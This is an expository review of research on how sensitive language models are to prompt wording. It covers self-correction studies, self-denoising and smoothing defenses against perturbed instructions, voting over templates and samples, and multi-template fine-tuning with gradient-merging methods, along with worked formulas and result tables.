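In the usual self-correction procedure, a model answers a question, is asked to review its answer for mistakes, and then answers again with that review in its context. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this without telling the models whether their answers were right. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

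| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies reported large gains on the same tests because they used the correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have, to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule the model never revises a right answer, so revision can't lower its score, and GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rises to 89.7%.

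Suppose a model's accuracy is *A*, and revision spoils a share *b* of its right answers and fixes a share *f* of its wrong ones. The new accuracy is

$$A'=A(1-b)+(1-A)f$$

If a model's accuracy *A* is 90% and it fixes a fraction *f* = 25% of its wrong answers, it gains 2.5 points. It loses that whole gain if it also changes more than about 2.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. For the same *f*, this limit is lower for a more accurate model, because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to lose.

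Asking a model to review its answer can add a new source of brittleness, because the request is itself a prompt and its wording affects the result. Llama-2 scored 43.5% on GSM8K when asked to assume the answer could be right or wrong, and 58% when asked to verify the answer and explain.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined a reported success for revision, on a task where the model has to write text that includes a long list of given concepts. Revision had raised the score from 53% to 61%, using seven model calls. But the review request spelled out requirements that the first prompt had left vague. When they put those requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 82% with one call, and revision then lowered the score to 75%. On this task, improving the badly worded prompt worked better than revising the answers and took fewer model calls.

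Newer models are better at revising their answers, mainly where answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, where a solution is hard to find but easy to verify. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 76% to 94% without making any right answers wrong. On the multiple-choice part of a general reasoning benchmark, the same model corrected its answers to 12.75% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%.

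On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, although it changed more than three quarters of its few right answers to wrong ones. Most of those right answers were probably guesses that revision replaced with other guesses.

Stav and colleagues compare revised answers with first answers, which ignores what else the extra calls could do. One round of revision takes three calls. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues spent three calls on three independent answers and took a majority vote, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%. (This was an earlier version of the model than the one in the table.)

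Results also depend heavily on the method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) compared several procedures on only about 100 questions per dataset. Averaged over models, one procedure without outside tools raised accuracy on GSM8K by 5 points and another lowered it by 19. The largest gain was 22 points on GPQA, the set of very hard science questions. Accuracy there started at 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's usual four options, so some of the first answers may have failed for reasons other than faulty reasoning, such as their format. DeepSeek-V3, whose training already included examples of checking and reflection, hardly improved.

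A model can fix a mistake during revision without having noticed it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected wrong answers to maths problems from three older models. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it fixed 29% of them when asked to check its work, presumably by solving the problem again. The other two models fixed 27% and 17%. Li gave the models only wrong answers, so these figures don't measure how many right answers they would have spoiled. Knowing that an answer is wrong may not help much. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini fixed only 16.9% of its errors after being told that its answers were incorrect.

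These studies measure accuracy, not whether revision makes a model respond more consistently to different wordings. It may not, because when the model reviews its answer to the movie-screen question, it still reads "because... Choose between:", and whatever pushed it towards the whispering couple the first time may do so again.

### Repairing the instruction

Models seem to be better at correcting other people's text than their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the fraction of its success that a model loses when the mistake is its own:

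$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the user's message}}$$

It averaged 64.5% over 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89%, so the models could often correct the mistake but did not do so unprompted. Planted mistakes may exaggerate the effect. Models caught only 4% to 11% of the mistakes they had really made, even when Tsui put those mistakes in the user's message. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that models without reasoning training can recover from errors planted in their reasoning.

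A damaged prompt arrives in the user's message, where on this evidence a model is more likely to correct it. It is also usually easier to see that "clahsify" is a misspelling than to see that an answer is wrong. Self-denoising makes use of this by having the model rewrite a damaged instruction before carrying it out. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, who are a different group from the one behind GEPA, tested three forms:

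- Plain self-denoising gives the model a request to restore the original sentence, three examples of damaged and restored instructions, and a list of words to leave alone, such as the labels "positive" and "negative".
- The iterative form feeds the result back in with the same request. It stops when the instruction no longer changes, or after five passes.
- The fine-tuned form first trains the model to make such repairs, using LoRA on 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean texts, and then runs the iterative procedure.

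The experiments used two models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, and three tasks with two possible answers each. The model judges whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA, whether a film review is positive in SST-2, and whether a text answers a question in QNLI. Each task had six instructions.

Two attack programs damaged the instructions. DeepWordBug changes characters, so "Evaluate the sentiment" becomes "Evaluane the sentiment". TextFooler replaces words with others that have similar word vectors, so the same phrase becomes "Estimating the emotion". Both searched for the changes that lowered accuracy most, so the accuracy losses are larger than ordinary typos would cause.

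The comparison also included three other methods. Perplexity smoothing masks the most important words in the instruction and fills the gaps with words that make it most probable under a small language model. Instruction ensembling has the model write five repaired versions of the instruction and takes a majority vote over the resulting answers. Representation alignment trains the model to bring its hidden state for a damaged instruction closer to its state for the clean one. The table gives the performance drop rate, which is the fraction of accuracy lost.

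| Treatment | Word changes | Character changes | Llama 3 | Flan-T5 | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 5.9% | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 18.2% | 11.0% | 21.4% | 7.8% | −16.3% |
| Instruction ensembling | 13.0% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 2.6% | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | 11.3% | 5.3% | 12.5% | 4.1% | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising | 13.0% | 1.6% | 12.2% | 2.5% | 41.7% |
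| Iterative self-denoising | 12.5% | 1.5% | 11.9% | 2.1% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned self-denoising | 7.2% | 3.0% | 8.2% | 2.1% | 59.2% |

Plain self-denoising removed about four fifths of the loss from character changes but only a quarter of the loss from word changes. Unlike a misspelling, which keeps most of the original word, a substitute word may keep none of it. Some of TextFooler's substitutes also have the wrong meaning. In one example in the repair prompt, "pair of sentences" has become "coupling of condemns", apparently because "sentence" can also mean "condemn". A model that fails to follow such an instruction isn't brittle in the strict sense, because the instruction's meaning has changed.

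Repeating the repair made little difference, and on QNLI it slightly increased the loss. The fine-tuned form was the best overall, but entirely because of its results on word changes. On character changes it did worse than the untrained form. Its training data included damage done to other datasets by both of the attack programs in the test, so the result doesn't show how well it would repair an unfamiliar kind of damage.

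The treatments differ less than the percentages in the last column suggest. Accuracy on clean instructions averaged about 80% for every treatment. Multiplying that by the share of accuracy kept on damaged instructions gives a rough accuracy on those instructions of 70% with no treatment, 73% with ensembling or alignment, 74% with plain or iterative self-denoising, and 75% with fine-tuned self-denoising. Fine-tuned self-denoising also lowers accuracy on clean instructions by a point. The performance drop rate doesn't include this loss because it compares each treatment with its own clean score.

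Training a model to gain one more point is probably not worthwhile for most developers, especially since plain self-denoising needs so few calls. All the questions in a task share one instruction, so the system repairs it only once. The iterative form takes at most five calls in total, while ensembling needs five for every question. If users write their own instructions, however, self-denoising takes at least one extra call per request.

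Perplexity smoothing failed in every column. A fluent instruction isn't necessarily the right one, and the small language model that scored fluency had no information about the task. The ensembling result is weaker evidence against voting than it seems, because the five versions were random samples of the model's repairs and were individually worse than the most probable repair, which plain self-denoising used. The experiment didn't test voting over several clean, human-written templates.

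The largest gap in the study is paraphrasing, which Agrawal and colleagues leave to future work. Self-denoising repairs damaged text, but "because... Choose between:" is undamaged. A repair model would probably return it unchanged, and the model being prompted would still get the movie-screen question wrong. The tests also cover only short classification instructions and two fairly small models.

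Repairing everything in the prompt would also be unsafe. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, a repair step that also corrected that sentence would make every answer "acceptable". Similarly, repairing a letter that a user wants proofread would remove the errors the model was asked to find. The system therefore has to identify which part of the prompt is the instruction, which is simple for a template but harder for a message typed as a single block. BATprompt avoids this difficulty by leaving damaged inputs as they are and searching for an instruction that works well on them.

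### Masking, filling in and voting

Self-denoised smoothing protects the input itself and combines repair with a vote. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, built it on an older technique called randomised smoothing. For a film review, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the review and hide a random selection of words in each.
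2. Have the model fill in the hidden words so that the text is fluent and keeps its meaning.
3. Have the model classify each completed copy.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

If an attacker has misspelt an important word, many of the copies will hide it, and the model will replace it with something plausible. When most of the words are hidden, the model has too little context to guess them, so the method deletes the gaps instead of filling them. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) switch from filling to deleting when 60% of the words are hidden.

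Unlike the other methods so far, this one can come with a guarantee. Suppose a review has *L* words, each copy leaves *n* of them visible, and an attacker changes *r*. A copy that hides all the changed words is identical to a copy of the original review, so it gets the same label. The attack can affect only the copies in which a changed word stays visible, and their share is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{L-r}{n}\Big/\binom{L}{n}$$

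If a label wins a share *p* of the votes on the original review, it wins at least *p* − Δ after the attack. As long as *p* − Δ is above 0.5, changing any *r* words cannot alter the result. The papers describe a slightly less strict version that multiplies Δ by a factor of at most 1.

If each copy of a 20-word review hides 14 words and shows 6, a single changed word is visible in 30% of copies, so the guarantee holds if the label wins more than 80% of the votes. With two changed words, at least one is visible in 52% of copies, and even a unanimous vote is not enough for the guarantee. Hiding 18 words would lower that 52% to 19% and the required share of votes to about 70%, but the model would then have to classify the review from two words.

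Similarly, a guarantee against two changed words always requires hiding more than 70% of the text. Ji and colleagues stop filling in gaps before that point, so in their setting the model's guesses can contribute only to guarantees against a single changed word, and all stronger guarantees depend on deletion.

The guarantee covers replacing words with any other words, so it includes typos within a word. It does not cover adding or removing words, so it excludes most paraphrases and typos that split a word in two. It does cover some changes that should affect the label. If it holds for one changed word, the label stays the same when "good" becomes "bad". In practice, the system has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

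Both papers report the same tests with Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on film reviews and news topics. The attacks could change up to 10% of the words and searched for changes that would fool the complete system, including the vote. The table gives accuracy.

| Method | Reviews, clean | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | News, clean | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
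| Masking and voting | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| Masking, repair and voting | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

Masking and voting without repair hardly improved on the plain model. The repair step raised accuracy under attack by 7.5 to 13 points and recovered the accuracy lost to masking on clean text. The attacks still lowered the full method's accuracy by 14 to 35 points. Zhang and colleagues name running time as the main limitation, because every question needs many copies and filling the gaps adds a call for each copy.

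### Voting over wordings

A template ensemble, which Seleznyov and colleagues included in their comparison on 52 tasks, applies aggregation to a fixed set of templates. It can take a vote or average the probabilities:

$$\hat y_{\text{vote}}=\arg\max_y\sum_{l=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_l=y],\qquad \hat y_{\text{average}}=\arg\max_y\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}p_l(y\mid x)$$

Here $\hat y_l$ is the answer under template *l*, and $p_l$ gives the probabilities under that template.

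Averaging and voting can disagree. Suppose three templates give the tall person, the correct answer, probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. The average is 0.42, so averaging picks the whispering couple, while voting picks the tall person by 2 to 1. Each template gets one vote however confident the model is under it, so a single template that goes badly wrong can't outweigh the other two. If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, the average is 0.62, so averaging is right and voting is wrong. Voting is therefore safer if some templates produce confident mistakes, and averaging is better if the model is confident mainly when it is right.

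Adding templates to a majority vote helps if each is right more often than not and they make different mistakes. If three templates are each right on 70% of questions and err independently, their majority answer is right on 78%. If each is right on only 40%, the majority answer is right on 35%.

Real templates don't err independently. In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) compared the mistakes of prompts for GPT-J-6B, an open model that had not been instruction-tuned. For an average pair of prompts, both failed on about 40% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the prompts had erred independently and each had been 60% accurate, that share would have been 25%. A majority vote over five prompts scored about two points above the average prompt on the natural language inference test CB and two points below it on RTE.

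The Ask Me Anything method changes both the prompts and the vote. The model first turns a statement such as "John went to the park" into a question, "Did John go to the park?", and then answers it from the given text. Varying the worked examples and the style of question produces three to six of these two-step chains per input. The method then combines their answers using weak supervision, which estimates without labelled data how accurate each chain is and which chains tend to err together.

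The estimate comes from how often the chains agree. If two chains usually agree with each other and a third often disagrees with both, the third is probably the least accurate. If errors are independent and a chain is right with probability *q*, the best weight for its vote on a two-way question is

$$w=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A chain that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the better chain outvotes two weaker ones. But agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy. On the movie-screen question, four templates agree on the wrong answer, and if they did so on most questions, weak supervision would treat them as the reliable ones.

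Weak supervision beat a majority vote by up to 8.7 points. It matched or beat the vote on 16 of 20 benchmarks and was at most a point worse on the other four. Much of the method's improvement comes from asking questions rather than from combining the answers. On CB, GPT-J-6B scored 25% with an ordinary prompt containing three examples, 83.3% on average with the individual chains, and 83.9% after aggregation. On RTE, however, the questions added only 3 points and aggregation added 13. Arora and colleagues suggest that questions work well because they are common in training text. In a sample of that text, open-ended questions appeared about 1,000 times as often as instructions to reply "True or False".

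A cleaner test of voting used ten PromptSource templates for each of four tasks and T0, a model already fine-tuned on such prompts. Voting scored 3.6 points higher than the average template, and weak supervision scored 6.1 points higher. Most of both gains came from CB, which has a very small test set. On RTE, voting lost 4 points, while weak supervision gained 5. Sadrieh later found many faulty templates in PromptSource, so weak supervision may have done better partly because it gives less weight to bad templates.

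If users write the whole prompt, the system has no fixed templates to vote over, so it has to generate paraphrases of each request. Two users who phrase the same request differently will then have their answers chosen by votes over different sets of paraphrases. Those answers should agree more often than two single answers would, provided the paraphrases differ enough from the original wording.

### Voting over samples

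Self-consistency also takes a vote, but all its answers come from the same prompt. The model samples each token from its predicted probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one, so it produces a different chain of reasoning each time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a rise in accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K for Google's PaLM-540B with 40 samples. The method works because there are many ways to get an arithmetic problem wrong, so wrong answers tend to agree with each other less often than correct ones do.

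Majority voting cannot remove a bias that the prompt introduces. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the most probable answer under that prompt, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose "because... Choose between:" gives the whispering couple, the wrong answer, a probability of 60%. A single sample is right 40% of the time, but a majority of 41 samples is right only about 10% of the time. If another template gives the tall person 60%, voting makes the model more consistent within each template but increases the disagreement between the two.

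A good deal of evidence shows that self-consistency raises accuracy even when the prompt is poor. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Google's LaMDA-137B scored 17.1% on GSM8K with correct worked examples and 14.9% when the examples contained mistakes. A majority vote over 40 samples raised the faulty prompt's score to 23.4%, which more than made up for the mistakes, but the correct prompt's 17.1% came from a single answer per question. Testing whether voting also narrows the gap between prompts would require giving both the same number of samples.

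A system can combine voting across samples with voting across templates without making more calls. Instead of drawing 40 samples from one template, it could draw eight from each of five. The mixed vote still averages out random reasoning errors, and the other templates may outvote a bad one. Both kinds of vote need comparable answers, so they suit labels, numbers and short facts but not essays. For essays, a system would need another step to choose or merge the drafts, and if a language model does that, the result could depend on how its prompt is worded.

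## What does training on many wordings achieve?

A developer who can change the model's weights can train it on many wordings and then call it once per question, instead of voting over several templates.

### From one template to many

Multi-template fine-tuning puts each training example into several templates instead of one. Let $x_{jl}$ be example *j* in template *l*, and $y_{jl}$ the answer that template asks for. With *m* examples and *k* templates, training minimises

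$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{k}-\log p(y_{jl}\mid x_{jl})$$

This loss is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability under every template. No term compares the answers across templates, so the model becomes consistent only by learning to answer correctly under each one. Training on many wordings is meant to teach the model what they have in common, so that it can handle new ones too.

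In early versions of this method, people wrote the templates, which limited how many there could be. *PAFT* (2025), short for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, uses a language model to write them. It builds a pool of candidate prompts for the task and rotates through them during fine-tuning. According to Sadrieh, it samples the paraphrases from a commercial model and switches to a new paraphrase after a fixed number of training steps. *PAFT* also reports that fine-tuning on one fixed prompt makes a model do much worse on prompts it has not seen. This matters to companies that fine-tune a model for a single task, because they often use only one prompt.

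Model developers use varied wordings too. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, a guide for developers, describes how the company prepares training data for its Nemotron models. Early versions of these models scored 82% on a set of questions that began with "Select the best answer" and 74% when the same questions began with "Which of the following is true?". Across internal science and mathematics tests, such changes moved accuracy by up to 15 points. For multiple-choice questions, the remedy has five steps:

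1. Developers write ten answer formats, such as a letter in double brackets, and five general instructions. Pairing them gives 50 starting points.
2. A program picks a style for each new prompt. It varies the sentence type, tone, strictness, length, subject area and order of the parts, which allows 3,240 combinations.
3. A large Qwen model writes a general instruction and a format instruction in that style.
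4. The same model checks the results, for example whether the instruction really asks for the intended format. Between 15% and 20% fail at least one of the basic checks.
5. A quarter of the training questions get one standard wording, and the rest get random wordings from a pool of about 1,000.

NVIDIA chose the 25% share through internal tests. The model did worse on the standard wording with too much variety and stayed sensitive to prompt wording with too little. The guide gives no before-and-after scores, so it is evidence that a large developer uses the method, but not of how well the method works. The pipeline leaves the question itself unchanged, so it doesn't train the model on typos or rewording in the question.

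The guide attributes much of the problem to answer formats. A model trained on only one format can solve a problem and still write the answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Hua and colleagues found this kind of apparent brittleness when they replaced rigid scoring with a judge.

### Four ways to fill a batch

Sadrieh's July 2026 thesis and a September 2026 paper by Sadrieh and Štefánik compare ways of training on many wordings. Both use 48 training datasets, which cover question answering, summarisation, paraphrase, sentiment and topic classification. The 11 test datasets cover different tasks, such as inference between sentences, word senses and everyday causal reasoning. Neither the test tasks nor their templates appear in training. All four models start as base models, without earlier instruction fine-tuning.

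Training processes examples in groups called batches. The comparison covers four ways to fill them. The table shows how each would fill a batch of eight from a dataset with four templates.

| Method | What a batch contains |
|---|---|
| One template per dataset | Eight questions, always in the same template |
| Full shuffling | A random mixture of questions and templates |
| All templates in one batch | Two questions, each in all four templates |
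| One template per batch | Eight questions in the first template, then the same eight in the second, and so on |

The first method, ordinary instruction fine-tuning, is the baseline. The last follows *PAFT*'s rotation. In the thesis, each batch comes from a single dataset, but each weight update combines several batches from different datasets, so it mixes prompts from different tasks even when each batch uses only one template.

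The main score is Rouge-L, which measures how much of the expected answer appears, in order, in the generated one. Let ℓ be the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If the generated text has $|g|$ words and the expected answer $|r|$, the usual version of the score is

$$\text{Rouge-L}=\frac{2\ell}{|g|+|r|}$$

An exact match scores 1. If a model answers the movie-screen question with "The couple behind me was whispering", it scores 2/(6 + 9), or 0.13, because the two options share "was" and "me" but in the opposite order, so only one of the two words counts. Wrong answers can therefore get some credit, and a Rouge-L of 0.5 doesn't mean half the answers are right.

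The table gives results from the paper. The first number in each cell is the average score over all templates. The second is the score with each dataset's worst template, averaged over the datasets. The last row, discussed below, involves no training.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
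| Full shuffling | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All templates in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One template per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| Four worked examples, base model | 0.457 / 0.296 | 0.192 / 0.056 | 0.660 / 0.469 | 0.375 / 0.211 |

The small models gained the most. With one template per batch, Llama3.2-1B's worst-template score rose from 0.210 to 0.363, while its average rose much less. Llama3.1-8B was the exception, as its average hardly changed and its worst-template score fell under all three multi-template methods.

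Some of the gain comes from longer training, since training on several templates multiplies the number of updates. To measure this, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the two small models on one template for five passes through the data instead of one. The worst-template score rose to 0.242 for Llama3.2-1B and 0.354 for Qwen3-0.6B. Extra training accounts for about a fifth of the improvement on the Llama model and a third on the Qwen model, and the variety of wordings probably accounts for most of the rest.

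A large gap between templates remained. Sadrieh and Štefánik put it at 40% to 57% of performance, depending on the method. The top of that range is close to the figure for ordinary fine-tuning. Based on their published scores, the average gap is 56% of the average score for ordinary fine-tuning and 40% to 45% for the three multi-template methods. Training on many wordings therefore removed about a quarter of the gap, measured as a share of the average score.

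The improvement also appears mostly in the models' written answers. When the researchers had the models rank the listed options, training with one template per batch changed worst-template accuracy by 1.5 points or less on every model. Sadrieh argues that ranking fails to detect brittleness, as the opening section explained. Another possibility is that varied training mainly teaches a model to give its answer in the expected form, which would fit NVIDIA's diagnosis. Users benefit in either case, because they receive written answers, not rankings. But the ranking results give little reason to think the models became better at understanding unfamiliar wordings.

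### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Sadrieh's thesis reports local variance, the variation in the score on a single question, for two kinds of test, which lets readers check directly whether insensitivity to wording carries over to new tasks. The first test uses new questions from the training datasets, in the templates used for training, and the second uses the 11 unseen datasets. The table compares full shuffling with the average of three models, each trained on a different single template.

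| Model | Change in local variance, familiar tasks and templates | Change in local variance, new tasks and templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −53% | −9% |
| Llama3.2-1B | −62% | −11% |
| Qwen3-8B | −32% | +3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | −76% | −14% |

Training on many wordings works well for tasks the model saw in training. A company that fine-tunes a model for one task, and can collect the ways its users phrase requests, could expect a large improvement. Most of the effect disappears on new tasks. One of these fully shuffled models produced the four-to-three split on the movie-screen question.

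The two tests differ in both tasks and templates, so they don't show which difference limits transfer. Testing new templates on familiar tasks would separate the two effects. It would also match the situation of a company whose users keep phrasing the same request in new ways.

### How many templates, and which ones?

Sadrieh trained the two small models on one, two or three templates per dataset, then on larger sets that averaged 5.3 and 6.3 templates. The table shows the worst-template Rouge-L on the unseen tasks.

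| Templates per dataset | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 0.379 | 0.326 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.269 |
| 5.3 on average | 0.441 | 0.309 |
| 6.3 on average | 0.452 | 0.375 |

Adding templates generally helped, but Llama3.2-1B did worse with three than with two, perhaps because the third template in each dataset is a poor one for that model. On familiar tasks, the gains were steadier and shrank as templates were added. Llama3.2-1B's average score on these tasks rose from 0.58 to 0.66 with the second template, but only from 0.68 to 0.71 between three templates and 5.3.

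The models in the last row of the table trained on more tasks as well as more wordings. The sets averaging 5.3 templates contain only wordings with the same expected answer text, and they leave out the ten datasets with fewer than three such wordings. The last row includes those datasets. Each additional template also adds training updates, which the experiment did not control for.

Training on a better single template did not work as well as training on several. Sadrieh used a trained model's scores to identify the best and worst template for each dataset, then trained new models on only the best or only the worst. For Qwen3-0.6B, training on the worst templates gave better results on unseen tasks than training on the best, so a template that suits a trained model is evidently not always a good one to train on. The two small models also had the same best template for only about 30% of the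 datasets, so the best template for one model is a poor guide to the best for another.

### Training against worked examples

Sadrieh and Štefánik also compared training with few-shot prompting. They gave the untrained base models four solved examples of the task before each question, in the same template as the question. The last row of the earlier table shows the results.

The examples helped three of the models, but less than even ordinary fine-tuning did. The two Llama base models largely failed to follow the prompt's format, and four examples only partly fixed this. Qwen3-8B already averaged 0.434 without training, compared with less than 0.1 for the others. With four examples, it averaged 0.660 and scored 0.469 with the worst template. Both scores are slightly higher than those of the same model trained with one template per batch, and slightly lower than those for full shuffling.

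This comparison favours prompting because the worked examples came from the test task and included the correct answers, while the trained models had no examples of that task. But it also puts prompting at a disadvantage because the prompted models were base models, which few people now use directly. A more useful test would give the worked examples to a model that has already had instruction fine-tuning. The scores for Qwen3-8B suggest that a method without training can come close to multi-template training on a capable model, though it needs a longer prompt for every question.

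### Conflicting gradients

The order of the training data could matter because different wordings of one question can pull the weights in different directions. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves each parameter the opposite way. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the same questions in templates A and B give the gradients

$$g_A=(4,\,3),\qquad g_B=(3,\,-1)$$

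Both gradients lower the first parameter, but A's gradient lowers the second parameter while B's raises it. The average gradient is (3.5, 1), so the second parameter moves only a third as far as it would under A alone, and in the wrong direction for B.

Cosine similarity measures how far two gradients point the same way overall:

$$\cos(g_A,g_B)=\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}=\frac{12-3}{5\times 3.16}=0.57$$

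A cosine similarity of 1 means that two gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Two gradients can point in fairly similar directions overall and still have opposite signs on half the parameters.

Sadrieh and Štefánik computed a separate gradient for each template in two Llama models, using the same questions for every template. The average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients was about 0.54 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger. The gradients of at least two templates had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters in the smaller model and 64% of the trainable parameters in the larger. These sign conflicts were most common in the early layers. In the attention layers of Llama3.1-8B, they affected 81% of parameters in the first block and 57% in the last. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that the early layers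 depend more on the surface form of a prompt.

These percentages overstate the conflict between templates. A parameter counts as conflicted if even one template's gradient differs in sign from the others, so the figure rises with the number of templates. If all the signs were random, five templates would conflict on 94% of parameters. Many conflicts may also involve gradients close to zero, where the sign means little. Gradients for two different questions in the same template would also differ in sign on many parameters, but the researchers don't report that percentage for comparison.

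Averaging the gradients shortened them by 18% to 20%. Sadrieh presents this as a harmful effect of the conflict, but it largely restates the cosine similarity of 0.54, because averaging five gradients of equal length with that similarity would shorten them by 20%.

Sadrieh and Štefánik use the conflict to explain why putting all templates in one batch does worse than using one template per batch, but the two methods' scores differ little. Averaged over the four models, the worst-template scores are 0.441 and 0.442, and putting all templates in one batch scores slightly higher on three of the four. However, its best-template score is lower on both small models.

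The explanation also has a theoretical problem. When steps are small, an update on template A followed by one on template B leads to almost the same place as two updates on the average of their gradients. Using one template per batch therefore spreads the conflict over several updates without removing it. AdamW, the optimiser used here, keeps a running average of recent gradients, which again combines the gradients of successive templates. Another disadvantage of batches that contain every template is that they hold fewer different questions.

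### Merging the gradients

Sadrieh's thesis offers a better test of whether the conflict matters, because it changes how the gradients combine and keeps the batches the same. Prompt-TIES adapts TIES, a technique for merging separately trained models. Each batch contains all the templates, and the method computes one gradient $g_l$ per template. It then takes three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each template's gradient, set the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
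2. **Elect a sign.** For each parameter, add up the trimmed gradients and take the sign of the total.
3. **Average those that agree.** For each parameter, average only the entries with the elected sign and ignore the rest.

If $\hat g_l^{(p)}$ is the trimmed entry for parameter *p*, and $A_p$ is the set of templates whose entry has the elected sign, the merged gradient is

$$\gamma^{(p)}=\text{sgn}\Big(\sum_l \hat g_l^{(p)}\Big),\qquad g_{\text{merged}}^{(p)}=\frac{1}{|A_p|}\sum_{l\in A_p}\hat g_l^{(p)}$$

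Suppose nothing is trimmed in the two-parameter example. The total for the second parameter is 3 − 1 = 2, so the elected sign is positive and only template A counts for that parameter. The merged gradient is (3.5, 3) instead of (3.5, 1).

Prompt-DARE differs only in the first step. It sets a random 20% of the entries to zero and multiplies the others by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so that each entry keeps the same value on average. Both methods must store one gradient per template, so five templates need five times the usual gradient memory. Sadrieh divides this memory among several processors.

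It isn't obvious why the merge should make a model more consistent. In the example, it lowers the loss for template A faster than the plain average would, but lowers the loss for template B more slowly. With many templates, the merge limits the influence of an unusual template, which may favour changes that work for most wordings. The thesis tests the outcome but not this mechanism.

The table shows local variance on the unseen tasks, counting only questions the model can solve under at least one template.

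| Model | Training | Plain average | Prompt-TIES | Prompt-DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | All weights | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Llama3.2-1B | All weights | 0.119 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Llama3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

Both merging methods nearly halved local variance in the small models, making answers to single questions steadier. Average Rouge-L fell by less than a point, except with Prompt-DARE on Llama3.2-1B, where it fell by 2.3 points. The worst-template score rose only slightly. On Llama3.2-1B, it reached 0.304 with Prompt-TIES, compared with 0.369 when training used one template per batch in the same study.

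The Prompt-TIES model is the second version of Llama3.2-1B in the opening section, which answers the movie-screen question correctly under all seven templates. On the six COPA questions that Sadrieh lists, it gets 29 of 42 answers right, compared with 20 for the fully shuffled model. But the selection favours it, because the shuffled model varied most on these questions, and another model would probably look steadier on them whatever its training.

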